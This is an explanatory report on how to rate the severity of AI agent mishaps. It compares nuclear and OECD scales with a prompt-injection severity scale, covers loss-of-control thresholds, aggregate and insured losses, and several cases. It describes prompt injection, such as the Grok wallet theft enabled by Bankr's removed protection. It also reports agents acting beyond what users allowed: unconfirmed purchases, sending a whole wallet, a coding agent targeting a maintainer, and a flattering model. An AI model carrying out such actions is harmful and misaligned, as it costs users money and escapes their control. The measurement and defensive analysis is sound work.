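### How the nuclear industry rates events that hurt nobody

In 1990 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency convened experts to create the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, or INES. It runs from Level 0, for events without safety significance, to Level 7. Severity rises about tenfold with each level, according to the IAEA's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)*. Levels 1 to 3 are "incidents" and Levels 4 to 7 are "accidents". A single death from radiation rates Level 4. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island was rated Level 5, and Chernobyl was rated Level 7.

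Raters score an event on its effect on people and the environment, the damage to radiation barriers inside the plant, and the loss of "defence in depth", meaning the layers of protection that stop a fault from becoming an accident. They keep the highest of the three ratings. The IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009) explains that the third criterion is needed because most events at nuclear sites are failures of equipment or procedure, and many harm nobody. If raters looked only at consequences, all the harmless failures would get Level 0, and the ratings would not distinguish a trivial fault from one that nearly caused an accident.

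For a research reactor, a fuel plant or a power reactor that is shut down, the rating for weakened defences takes three steps:

1. Work out the worst consequences if every safety provision had failed.
2. Count the independent safety layers that were still in place, and read a basic level from a table.
3. Consider adding one level if a common cause knocked out several protections, or if the procedures or the safety culture were poor.

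An event with no actual consequences can't be rated above Level 3. Level 3 applies only where a total failure could have caused an accident of Level 5 or higher, and the maximum is lower for smaller hazards, such as a small medical source in transit. If each level is taken literally as ten times more severe than the one below, a near miss at a plant capable of a Level 7 accident is rated at most about a ten-thousandth as severe as that accident.

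The IAEA treats damage to the barriers inside a plant as an actual consequence, so it can justify a higher level. Three Mile Island reached Level 5 because much of the reactor core melted, even though the containment building held in most of the radioactive material and the public received very small doses. The IAEA also rates large releases by the amount of material that escaped instead of the doses people received, since a quick evacuation can keep doses low after a serious accident. The equivalent for money would be to rate a mistaken $30 million transfer by its realised loss of $30 million, not its net loss, even if the bank recovered the money the next day.

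### Incidents and hazards

The OECD separates actual harm from potential harm. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead" to such harm. The paper classes near misses as hazards, whereas Wei and Heim class them as incidents, so counts of "AI incidents" may differ in whether they include near misses.

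Each category has grades of severity. A serious incident involves a death or a comparably serious harm. A disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. Potential harm has only two grades, hazard and serious hazard, and a serious hazard is anything that could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster. An event that might have killed one person therefore gets the same label as one that might have brought down a country's power grid.

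A mishap often needs more than one label. Perset and Aranda count financial harm as harm to property, so if an agent deletes a company's database and the company loses an hour of business, the deletion is an incident even if the backup works. If losing the records permanently would have ruined the company, the deletion was arguably a serious hazard too, and recording it only as an "incident" leaves out the greater harm that the company avoided by luck.

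### Seven levels for agents that use tools

Unlike INES and the OECD's categories, the scale in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, July 2026) was made for software agents, and it is the most detailed scale of that kind. It was designed for prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in an email or file that the agent will read. The scale rates the worst thing the agent did, from L0 to L6, whereas tests of such attacks usually report only whether the attack succeeded.

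| Level | What the agent did | Example with office tools |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | nothing harmful | refuses the planted instruction, or does only what the user asked |
| L1 | tried something harmful, but a control blocked it | calls a tool that a defence has removed |
| L2 | completed a reversible action affecting only its user | creates a draft |
| L3 | completed an irreversible action affecting only its user | deletes a file from a drive with no version history |
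| L4 | reached another party, an outside address or shared data | emails the attacker |
| L5 | expanded someone's privileges | shares a file, which gives an outsider standing access |
| L6 | completed a chain of harmful actions that grew worse | sends data out, then deletes the sent message |

The rater checks each completed action in a fixed "gate order". If the action expanded privileges, it is L5. If it did not but reached anyone else, it is L4. If it did neither, its reversibility determines whether it is L3 or L2. The episode takes the level of its worst action, but rises to L6 if at least two harmful actions were completed and their severity increased from one to the next.

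This order has some odd results. Sending a stranger an unwanted calendar invitation is L4, although the user can cancel it, while permanently deleting the only copy of the user's dissertation is L3. Deleting a company's live database is L4 whether or not the backup works, because the database is shared data, so the scale does remove luck from that rating. For a private file, the level still depends on whether the drive keeps old versions.

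Owiredu-Ashley tested the scale in AgentDojo, a simulated office with email, a calendar and file storage. A program rated 410 episodes involving four models, and only GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, did anything harmful. The published counts add up to 94 harmful episodes: 11 at L3, 79 at L4, one at L5, three at L6 and none at L1 or L2. In effect, the experiment mainly tested whether the scale separates L4 from L0.

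The scale still showed outcomes that the attack success rate missed. One defence removed risky tools, including the one for sending email, and cut the measured success rate from 40% to 0%. But in one of 55 episodes, the agent invited the attacker's address to a calendar event and put the message there, which rated L4 on the scale although the benchmark counted it as a successful defence. A second defence, which marks untrusted text so the model can recognise it, lowered the success rate from 48% to 40%, while episodes at L5 or L6 rose from one to three. Owiredu-Ashley reads this as a warning that a defence can make the worst cases worse, but one against three in 50 episodes could easily be chance.

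Three newer models also rated 188 of the episodes from plain descriptions. They matched the program's level 86% to 97% of the time and agreed closely with one another (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement). Half of those episodes were harmless and most of the others were L4, which made agreement easier. All three models rated every escalating chain as L4.

The scale needs one change before it can rate ordinary mishaps. The program counts an action as harmful only if its details match the attacker's goal, such as the address where the attacker wanted the data sent. An ordinary mishap has no attacker, so an agent that wiped a database by mistake would get L0. The obvious fix is to compare the action with what the user asked for, but this is harder because users rarely list everything they don't want. The program also gives L0 to any action that only reads data, including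 looking through a stranger's files.

### A $30 purchase and a $30 million transfer

Suppose a user asks an agent to compare kettle prices, and it orders a $30 kettle from a shop that gives no refunds. Another agent, which handles a company's payments, sends $30 million to the wrong account, and the recipient empties it. Both actions are irreversible. Neither gives anyone new privileges, and both send money to another party, so both are L4.

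The losses from the kettle purchase and the transfer are six orders of magnitude apart. The purchase is 7.5 orders of magnitude below a $1 billion threshold, and the transfer is 1.5 below it. On the five-level money scale, the purchase is "negligible" and the transfer is "substantial".

The shared level correctly reflects that both agents could pay a stranger without asking anyone first. An engineer would want to fix that in both systems, and would be right to learn from the kettle purchase before the transfer happened. But the level doesn't measure the size of the loss, so we can't use it to calculate how far either event was from a disaster threshold. The scale can even rank a smaller loss above a larger one. If the shopping agent had also shared the receipt with an outsider without being asked, the purchase at L4 followed by the sharing at L5 would make the episode L6, two levels above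 the $30 million transfer.

L1 groups together near misses with very different stakes. If a bank's limit had blocked the $30 million transfer, it would have been L1, and so would a blocked order for the kettle. The scale grades what the agent completed and captures very little of what it nearly did. A useful record of a mishap would need at least the level and the loss, plus an estimate of what was at stake for near misses.

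### Scales for losing control

Some of the most worrying near misses involve loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside the control of its developer or user. Gomez and colleagues consider the definitions immature for loss of control, large-scale manipulation and psychological harm, but they describe missing categories in severity scales only for the last two. For loss of control, they recommend international escalation as soon as a system has evaded its developer's control, before anyone grades the harm. This is reasonable for an alarm, but it gives no way to rank an agent that briefly got around a network filter against one that copied itself to a thousand servers.

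Their framework does have a middle outcome, an "alert", for events that fall short of escalation. They tried it on ten documented incidents and gave one alert to what they call a strong near miss. Researchers had gotten into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in less than three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. Another alert went to an incident in which a coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer after he rejected its work.

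RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* reports a similar gap, with no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. Several people have proposed scales that might supply them:

- The Future Society, a policy non-profit, set out three stages in 2025, which Gomez and colleagues summarise. An incident is contained and recoverable, an emergency needs immediate national or international intervention, and a crisis causes large-scale harm.
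- Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, use five levels based on warning signs. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same warning sign. Level 3 covers consistent patterns across deployments. Level 4 brings in widespread incidents, strategic concealment and measurable harm, and at Level 5 corrective measures no longer work.
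- Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates events in which regaining control would be "extremely costly" from those in which it would be impossible. He divides the costly ones into accidental and adversarial cases and maps three severity classes onto scenarios. Accidental cases call for automatic circuit-breakers, and adversarial ones for measures that escalate by degrees.

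The five levels from Tkeshelashvili and colleagues are the easiest to apply to today's agents, but they mix how bad an event was with how often it happened. A single near miss that could have done enormous damage but did no measurable harm would probably stay at Level 2, while a run of similar, trivial oddities would reach Level 3. This suits the levels' purpose, which Verma describes in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* as helping policymakers decide when to intervene. It also makes the levels less useful for comparing one event with another. Gruetzemacher's classes start at the catastrophic end, far above the severity of a deleted database.

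### Where "could have" stops

Every rating of a near miss depends on what could have happened, and that changes with how many assumptions people add. If the backup had failed, the deleted database would have cost $2 million. If the database had held a hospital's drug records, patients might have died. If the same agent had been working in a thousand hospitals, the deaths might have passed 100. With enough assumptions, any mistake reaches a disaster threshold. Someone who fears AI will keep adding them, while a company that sells agents will stop at the first. The OECD's word "plausibly" doesn't settle who is right.

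The best reply is to change only whether the safeguards held. The company and the contents of its database stay as they were, so the worst case excludes the hospitals. INES raters do something close to this when they ask what would have happened if all the safety provisions had failed and then count the layers that remained. The worst case for the kettle is a $500 loss if the agent had a card with a $500 limit, and a $30 million loss if it could draw on a company account holding that much.

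Rough failure rates for the safeguards let us express this as an expected loss. Suppose, as before, that losing the database costs $2 million, the backup fails one time in 20, and a permission limit, where there is one, fails one time in 10. The expected loss is then $2 million multiplied by the failure rate of each safeguard that was still in place.

| Event | Realised loss from rebuilding | Action level | Safeguards still standing | Expected loss | Gap to $1 billion |
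|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission limit blocks the deletion | none | L1 | limit and backup | $10,000 | 5.0 |
| Agent deletes the database, backup works | none | L4 | backup | $100,000 | 4.0 |
| Agent deletes the database, backup fails | $2 million | L4 | none | $2 million | 2.7 |

The first two rows have the same realised loss, and the last two have the same action level. Expected loss differs across all three, but calculating it requires failure rates that few companies have measured.

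Multiplying the rates also assumes that the safeguards fail independently. If the key behind the permission limit can also delete the backups, one failure removes both safeguards. The expected loss in the first row is then a tenth of $2 million, or $200,000, which is 20 times the estimate that assumes independence. INES raters can add a level, or about a factor of ten, for common causes like this.

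Nuclear operators can count their layers of defence because someone designed and documented them. Even so, the IAEA's manual runs to about 200 pages and has three procedures for rating weakened defences. An agent's safeguards may be only a prompt that somebody switched off and an untested backup, and outsiders usually learn about them from the company's own account. The method is therefore hardest to use for the break-ins of 2026, where measured damage was small and most of the severity lies in what could have followed.

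The IAEA also leaves malicious acts out of INES, so anyone adapting it would need new rules for cases where a stranger tricks an agent into handing over money. The IAEA warns against using the ratings to compare the safety of facilities or countries, partly because they differ in how they report minor events. Comparing AI companies would raise the same problem, since the company that reported its near misses most honestly would look the most dangerous. In discussing fines, Wei and Heim make the related point that a voluntary system meant for learning stops working if the people who report expect to be punished.

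## Adding up many small losses

The hypothetical coding agent that costs its users an average of $10 a session would do $1 billion of damage over 100 million sessions. It would delete 10,000 live databases, and 500 of those deletions would cost $2 million each because the backups failed. A scale that rates each event separately would record 500 "substantial" losses and no disaster.

Road crashes kill about 40,000 people a year in the United States, but rarely more than a few at once, so hardly any would meet a threshold of 100 deaths. A single airliner crash can meet it, even though driving is more dangerous per mile than flying. Similarly, the developer of a widely used agent makes one decision, such as whether deletions need a person's approval, and the harm from that decision is the total across all users.

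How much small losses matter depends on how quickly large ones become rare. If losses ten times bigger are exactly ten times rarer, those between $10,000 and $100,000 add up to as much as those between $10 million and $100 million. If large losses are rarer than that, small ones make up most of the total, and if they are more common, a few very large ones do. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists losses linked to generative AI ranging from 812 Canadian dollars over an airline chatbot's false promise to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The settlement is about 98% of the listed total, excluding a pending lawsuit. Few of the cases involve agents, though, and nobody seems to have published a loss distribution for agent mishaps.

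### Twenty thousand losses of $50,000

It takes 20,000 losses of $50,000 to make $1 billion, or 1,000 losses of $1 million. Public records contain far fewer. Halamish and Tokarev (2026), in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, started with 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026, taken from incident databases, the security press and user forums. They used an AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, to clean and group the reports, then reviewed the results by hand. That left 344 cases relevant to companies. In 188 of them an AI system did harm without an attacker, and 137 involved real damage:

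- 65 deletions of data or code
- 30 disruptions of a service or of physical operations
- 23 cases of hidden corruption, such as invented records
- 19 cases of financial harm

A chart in the same report gives 69 deletions, 29 cases of hidden corruption and only 10 of financial harm. The report also has 59 cases of poor access control and 22 of exposed data. Added to the 137, these make 218, so some cases presumably belong to more than one group. The overall count is probably about right, but the number of financial cases is uncertain by a factor of two.

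| Cases counted | Total at $50,000 each | Total at $1 million each | Average loss needed for $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 188 with no attacker | $9.4 million | $188 million | $5.3 million |
| 137 with real damage | $6.9 million | $137 million | $7.3 million |
| 65 deletions | $3.3 million | $65 million | $15 million |
| 19 with financial harm | $1.0 million | $19 million | $53 million |

Halamish and Tokarev give no total for the money lost, but they mention one runaway bill of $47,000, so $50,000 is a reasonable guess for a bad case. At $50,000 each, the 137 damaging cases would total about $6.9 million, which is 2.2 orders of magnitude below $1 billion. The true number of mishaps would have to be about 146 times the recorded number for losses to reach $1 billion.

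Halamish and Tokarev work for Cyera, which sells data security and benefits if agents look dangerous, so they may have sorted borderline cases in a way that makes agents look worse. But their sources also miss many cases, and they expect that they undercounted failures that leave no trace. They found 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise from December, which they attribute to people starting to leave coding tools unattended. More use and more reporting would produce the same rise even if each session had become safer.

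A survey suggests that the public record misses nearly all agent incidents. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), 65% of organisations reported at least one agent-related incident in the past year. The survey also found that 61% had data exposed and 43% had operations disrupted as a result, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Unchecked AI Agents Cause Cybersecurity Incidents at Two Thirds of Firms* adds that 35% reported financial losses. These percentages are probably shares of the organisations that had an incident, which would mean that about 23% of all organisations surveyed lost money. If they were shares of all organisations, 94% of those with an incident would have had data exposed, which seems too high.

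The United States has roughly 20,000 companies with 500 or more employees. If 23% of them, or 4,600, lost money to AI agents in a year, the total would reach $1 billion at an average loss of $217,000, which is plausible for a large company. This is the best numerical argument for adding losses up.

The estimate also rests on a survey commissioned by Token Security, which sells tools for managing the accounts and keys that software uses, so a high incident rate helps its sales. People who answer surveys about agent security may also have had more trouble than most, and "financial loss" could mean a few hours of staff time. Still, 82% of organisations had discovered agents they didn't know about, so some may have missed incidents. The 4,600 companies are at least 240 times the number of financial cases in Cyera's count, so either almost all of these losses stay private or many were too small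 for anyone to write about.

### One fault, many users

Correlated failures can cause a much larger loss in a single year than independent failures with the same average. Suppose 20,000 companies use the same agent and each has a 1% chance per year of losing $50,000. The expected total is $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation is $50,000 × √(20,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about $0.7 million, so nearly every year's total falls between $8 million and $12 million. If a single fault hits either every company or none, the expected total is still $10 million, but each year has a 1% chance of a $1 billion loss and a 99% chance of no loss. An insurer can pay for independent losses out of premiums but would need $1 billion available for the shared fault.

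Insurers worry that one AI failure could cause many losses at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* in November 2025 that the industry can't afford an AI provider's mistake that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". The total would reach $1 billion with 1,000 losses of $1 million each, or 10,000 losses of $100,000 each.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes where such a mistake could start. Three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, and three cloud companies provide about 60% of the computing that agents run on. Widely used applications are another weak point. Researchers found a flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce that could have leaked customer data from every agent built on it. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares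 55 threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions and concludes that dependence on a few model providers is the one genuinely new problem for insurers. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re also warns of simultaneous losses (Bolivar, *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*). So does the Swiss Re Institute, quoted by Reinsurance News, though it adds that data on actual losses remains very limited.

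So far this warning rests on structure and on demonstrations of universal vulnerabilities. Trout and colleagues know of no major loss from one, and they give reasons why a shared fault might stay contained. Providers run several model families that fail in different ways, most application developers keep a rival's model ready as a backup, and quick patching removes old flaws. The backup helps if the main model goes offline, but not if the main model stays online and deletes things.

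A behavioural fault can reach all of a model's users at once. In 2025 OpenAI made GPT-4o, then a widely used model, more flattering, and withdrew the change a week later after complaints. It is less clear whether a fault like that would cause thousands of deletions, because companies give the same model different permissions, instructions and data. The CrowdStrike outage did not depend on companies having similar setups, since the faulty update crashed the machines by itself.

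Trout and colleagues also describe a disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage, the same as the Forecasting Research Institute's dollar threshold. Two million losses of $50,000 would add up to that amount. Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, calls the figure a scenario, not a forecast, and notes criticism that Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, profits from demand for specialist AI cover. Trout's co-authors include people from insurers, brokers, universities, Anthropic and OpenAI, so other interests are also behind the report, but only Trout endorses every claim.

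### What insurers have excluded

Many insurers have prepared to stop covering AI. W.R. Berkley proposed to refuse any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of it. AIG and Great American were among the others that asked American regulators for exclusions, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording, introduced an optional exclusion for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. In July it confirmed it was drafting exclusions for agents. CSIS, citing reporting by The Information, says state regulators approved more than 80% of insurers' requests. Insurers might not use the exclusions, and AIG has said it has no current plans to apply its own.

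Trout and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents is in policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it. Specialist insurers sell explicit cover, but CSIS reports limits of $25 million to $50 million per customer. At those limits, 20 to 40 full claims would total $1 billion.

The exclusions are good evidence that insurers can't price the risk but weak evidence that agents have caused large losses. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, lists the size of the possible losses and insurers' limited knowledge of how customers use AI among the main obstacles. Much of insurers' fear comes from lawsuits over copyright, defamation and similar harms that have little to do with deleted databases. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 market participants in mid-2025 and conceded that most answers reflected opinion rather than data. Insurers that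 exclude AI and specialists that sell AI cover both benefit from describing the risk as large, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a large risk than it seems.

### Payments as a ceiling

The amount of money agents handle also limits the guesswork, since an agent can't send away more than it can reach. Harvey, in *Who Pays the Agent?*, a report by the crypto trading firm Keyrock with three companies in the field, counts 176 million payments by agents, totaling $73 million and averaging about 41 cents each. ForkLog's *Keyrock Identifies Cryptocurrencies as Financial Base for AI Agents* gives the period as May 2025 to April 2026. If all of that money had gone astray, the loss would still have been 1.1 orders of magnitude below $1 billion.

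Much less of the money may have come from agents. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, a study from the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) traced $52.7 million through x402, the most widely used system for such payments, between May 2025 and September 2026. Removing addresses that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers left $25.6 million. A strict test attributed 0.6% of that (about $150,000) to agents, and a lenient one attributed 7.5% (about $1.9 million). Both tests may miss agents that repeatedly buy a single service at a fixed price, because their payments look like an ordinary script's.

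The $73 million is an upper limit only on losses from overpaying or paying the wrong party through these systems. A theft could take everything in an agent's wallet, and an agent that has spent $5 on data may control a wallet holding $5 million. The count also leaves out bank transfers, card purchases, trades on exchanges, and losses that involve no payment, such as a deleted database.

Keyrock found that 98.6% of the payments used USDC, a digital token meant to stay worth one dollar, so a collapse in its price would hit nearly every paying agent at once. The OECD's *AI Agents Conduct $73 Million in Autonomous Crypto Payments* (2026), an entry in an automated incident monitor, classes the payments as a hazard for this reason. If USDC did collapse, though, the agents would have caused little of the loss. Of the 13 articles grouped under the OECD entry, the monitor's software labelled seven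 as hazards and six as background information, although most report the same figures. Anyone who adds up tracker entries without reading them will count some that involve no mishap.

### Would ordinary software be a disaster too?

Any widely used technology will cross a fixed threshold if its losses are added up for long enough, so a cumulative scale with no other rules would put spreadsheets and email in the same class as a dam failure. Americans lost nearly $21 billion to cybercrime in 2025, according to FBI figures in Insurance Business' *The espionage threat just got faster, cheaper, and harder to stop*. That is about $1 billion every 17 days, but nobody reports it as 21 separate disasters.

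The objection is right about raw totals. A fairer sum covers a fixed period and subtracts the losses that people would have caused doing the same work, since human engineers delete databases too:

excess loss = N × (p_agent − p_human) × L

N is the number of sessions, L is the cost of an unrecovered deletion, and the two p's are the chances that the agent or a human engineer causes one in a session. The hypothetical agent permanently loses a database once in 200,000 sessions. If human engineers do so once in 400,000, the agent's excess over 100 million sessions is $500 million, half of the raw total. If they do so once in 100,000, the excess is minus $1 billion, which means the agent saves its users money even though it destroys $1 billion of data. Few companies know how often their agents or their engineers cause such losses.

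A rule about causes can separate one large event from many small ones. Storm reinsurance contracts commonly treat all damage within 72 hours as a single event, and Carlini's question uses a window of the same length. Trout and colleagues suggest that AI insurance policies could likewise specify when several losses count as one. Under a rule requiring both a shared fault and a short window, a bad update that wiped 20,000 databases over a weekend would count as one $1 billion event, but 20,000 unrelated deletions over a year would not.

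Most forecast questions count single events, so damage done in one weekend could qualify, but small losses added up over a year would not. This suits forecasts of sudden shocks, which can bankrupt insurers and overwhelm emergency services. Someone deciding whether an agent is worth using needs the year's total losses, minus what people would have lost without the agent.

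## How much was lost in purchases, mistaken transfers and drained wallets

In the best-documented case, defensible figures for the loss from a single transfer range from zero to more than half a million dollars. Yet mishaps with an agent's money should be the easiest to place on a scale of realised loss, because what the agent loses already has a price.

### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

In February 2026 Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde a wallet holding $50,000 worth of SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain. The agent was supposed to trade it up to $1 million, according to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*. It also had an account on X, where it soon became popular. Strangers created a memecoin (a token that people trade mostly as a joke) named after the agent and sent its wallet 5% of the supply for free.

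On 22 February an X user told the agent that his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and needed 4 SOL, about $320, for treatment. The agent had been sending small gifts to people who begged. It tried to send another but instead sent its entire holding of 52,439,283 tokens, which had a quoted value of $441,788.

Pash, writing as pashpashpash, in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, traced the mistake to a crash:

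1. The agent's session failed because the name of a tool call exceeded a limit of 200 characters. The software normally prompts the agent to save important facts before it condenses a long conversation, but the crash skipped that step.
2. Pash started a new session and told the agent to read its old conversations. From these it recovered the habit of buying tokens and giving them away, but not the fact that it already held 52 million of them.
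3. The agent bought about $300 worth of tokens for the gift and checked its balance only afterwards. It treated the whole balance as the new purchase and sent all of it.

*"Uncle was pinched by a lobster" tricked out of 440,000 dollars* (Chloe, 2026) attributes the transfer to a misplaced decimal instead. In that account, the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens and sent a thousand times as many. Pash's explanation fits the figures better. At the quoted price, 52,439 tokens were worth $442, while $320 would have bought about 38,000. It would also be a strange coincidence if a thousand times the intended gift equalled everything in the wallet.

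Some people on X suspected a publicity stunt. One of them noted that the recipient moved his proceeds to a wallet that already contained $50,000, according to *AI bot's tipping blunder hands $450,000 memecoin pile* (Godbole, 2026). This is weak evidence, but Pash did benefit from the attention, because his agent earned fees whenever the token traded. If he staged the transfer, it was not a mishap and the loss was zero.

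### How a thin market separates the figures

The recipient sold the tokens within about fifteen minutes for roughly $40,000, or 9% of their quoted value. The quoted value is the number of tokens multiplied by the price of the latest trade, which may have involved only a few of them. A large sale pushes the price down as it goes.

Many memecoins trade against an automated pool that holds the token on one side and a currency such as SOL on the other. If a pool holds x tokens and y dollars' worth of currency, the quoted price is y/x. Under a common pricing rule that keeps x × y constant, someone who sells s tokens receives, before fees,

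y × s / (x + s)

The quoted value of those tokens is s × y/x, and the seller gets the fraction x / (x + s) of it. Selling as many tokens as the pool already holds brings in half the quoted value, and selling ten times as many brings in one-eleventh. The recipient got about one-eleventh, as would happen with a single pool holding 5.2 million tokens and $44,000 of currency. Nobody could have taken more than $44,000 out of such a pool, however many tokens they sold.

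The real market was probably deeper than that. The formula implies that the sale pushed the price down by about 99%, yet Pash reports that the token's total value recovered within an hour. People traded about $42 million of the token in 24 hours, so selling gradually might have raised much more than $40,000. But the mistake attracted many of those traders, and the agent might have scared off buyers if it had tried to sell its whole holding.

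| Figure | What it measures | Gap to $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| almost $550,000 | the same tokens at a later price | 3.3 |
| $442,000 | quoted value at the time of the transfer | 3.4 |
| about $250,000 | an early estimate | 3.6 |
| $40,000 | what the recipient sold the tokens for | 4.4 |
| nothing | Pash's own money lost beyond the intended gift | none |

The $250,000 figure comes from the agent's post about the mistake and from early coverage such as Sikder's *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* (2026).

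People warning about agents will quote $442,000, or the $450,000 in Pash's title. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation*, an entry in its automated incident monitor, gives $441,000 and classes the transfer as an incident that caused financial harm. The high figure is a fair measure of how much the agent could spend with no limit or second check.

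The loss could be put at $40,000, because that is all the cash anyone got. A stricter estimate would be zero, because the agent meant to give away the $300 of tokens it had bought and had got everything else it sent for free. The wallet also held more than $300,000 by the end of the weekend, thanks to trading fees and renewed interest.

The best figure to compare with a disaster threshold is $40,000. Zero is too low because the agent owned the other tokens, and losing a gift is still a loss. The quoted value is too high because nobody showed that the tokens could have been sold for that much. The net loss is also $40,000, since the recipient apparently kept the money and the fees were new income, not returned funds.

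### Eggs, a vending machine and a cloud bill

Most losses in ordinary currency are easier to price. In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at *The Washington Post*, asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites on a person's behalf, to find him cheap eggs. It ordered a dozen for delivery without asking, for $31.43 including fees and tip. OpenAI conceded that Operator should have asked for confirmation. The case is almost identical to the invented $30 kettle purchase, but Fowler received the eggs, so his net loss was smaller than the bill.

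Anthropic has let its model Claude run small shops as an experiment. In the company's office in 2025, the agent's funds fell from about $1,000 to under $800, partly because it sold goods below cost. Later that year, a version called Claudius ran a vending machine in the newsroom of *The Wall Street Journal*, where reporters talked it into giving away its stock, including a games console. The agent ended with a deficit of more than $1,000. The reporters were testing it with Anthropic's consent, so the result is better evidence of how easily people can talk an agent out of money than of how often they do.

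An accounting agent ran up a larger bill, about $50,000, without anyone trying to fool it. Mandiant, Google Cloud's security business, describes how the agent got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 expensive calls to software services in under an hour, according to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026). An earlier edition of Mandiant's report, *AI risk and resilience* (2026), had already warned that the most pressing problems are rarely novel attacks specific to AI.

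*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) gives more detail, though second-hand. The agent was reconciling ledgers at a global financial-services company when it came across a corrupted empty value. A formatting tool failed, and the agent kept trying to correct the record instead of stopping. Churchill recommends a spending limit that the software checks before each paid call, because an alert afterwards comes too late. His company runs agents and promotes this kind of control, but the advice fits the case, since a $500 cap would have stopped the agent at about 1% of the eventual bill.

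The loop made more than four calls a second, at about $3.30 each. Left alone for a 60-hour weekend, the agent would have spent about $3 million. Spending $1 billion would have taken it 20,000 hours, or more than two years, and someone would surely have noticed before then. A thousand agents sharing the fault could spend that much in 20 hours if none ran out of credit.

The loop also disrupted live business transactions. The $50,000 does not include the cost of that disruption, and neither account gives an estimate of it. For a financial company, it could easily have exceeded the cloud bill.

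### Thefts through an agent or around it

Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent far more than the 4 SOL its recipient had asked for. In other cases an outsider set out to take the money. Some of these outsiders gained access through the agent, while in the remaining cases the agent's only role was owning the wallet.

Bankr lets people trade cryptocurrency by posting messages, and it automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including the account of Grok, xAI's chatbot. In May 2026 an outsider manipulated Grok into issuing a transfer instruction, and Bankr's agent carried it out, sending the outsider three billion DRB tokens. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* gives two values for the tokens, roughly $150,000 and $174,000. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* gives a range of $150,000 to $200,000,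 then a narrower one of $155,000 to $180,000.

The thief quickly sold the tokens. About 80% of the funds later came back, and the remaining 20% is in dispute. The net loss is therefore $30,000 to $40,000 at quoted prices. The realised loss is harder to state because the coverage doesn't give the sale price, and the market for three billion memecoin tokens may have been thin, like Lobstar Wilde's. It is also unclear whether the 80% refers to tokens or to the sale proceeds.

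A group representing DRB holders says the thief offered to return the funds only after the community had identified him. If so, the loss was $35,000 rather than $174,000 because he failed to hide his identity. Bankr's software was also partly at fault. BeInCrypto reports that an earlier version of Bankr's agent ignored replies from Grok to prevent this kind of manipulation, but a rewrite removed that protection. Bankr has since restored a stricter version.

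The theft from AIXBT, an agent that posts about cryptocurrency markets, belongs in a different group, although it looks similar. In March 2025 an outsider got into its operators' control panel and had the system send away about 55 ether, worth roughly $106,000. The operator said nobody had manipulated the AI model. An ordinary program with the same control panel would have lost the same money, so very little of the loss is the agent's doing. The price is also more reliable here, because the ether market is so large that a sale of this size barely moves it, and the paper loss is therefore about the same as the realised loss.

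METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, disclosed in August that an attacker had got an exposed agent to reveal a key to a model provider's services, then used it for three weeks. The stolen usage would have cost about $600,000, but METR lost nothing on the credits because the provider had donated them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* notes that the $600,000 is a commercial value, not a direct financial loss. The provider paid to run the computers, presumably much less than it charges customers, but it could also have lost sales if the thief would otherwise have paid.

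People are still far more lucrative targets than agents. In early 2026 the security company CertiK reported that one person had lost $284 million to a scam, according to Tom's Hardware's *$40 million worth of crypto stolen from Step Finance* (2026). That is about 1,600 times the quoted value of the tokens from Grok's wallet. This doesn't show that agents are harder to fool, because they may just hold less money so far.

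### Moonwell's faulty price

Moonwell is a blockchain lending service. Borrowers deposit tokens as collateral, and if the collateral falls too far in value, anyone may repay part of the debt and take the collateral at a discount. The software reads token prices from a component called an oracle.

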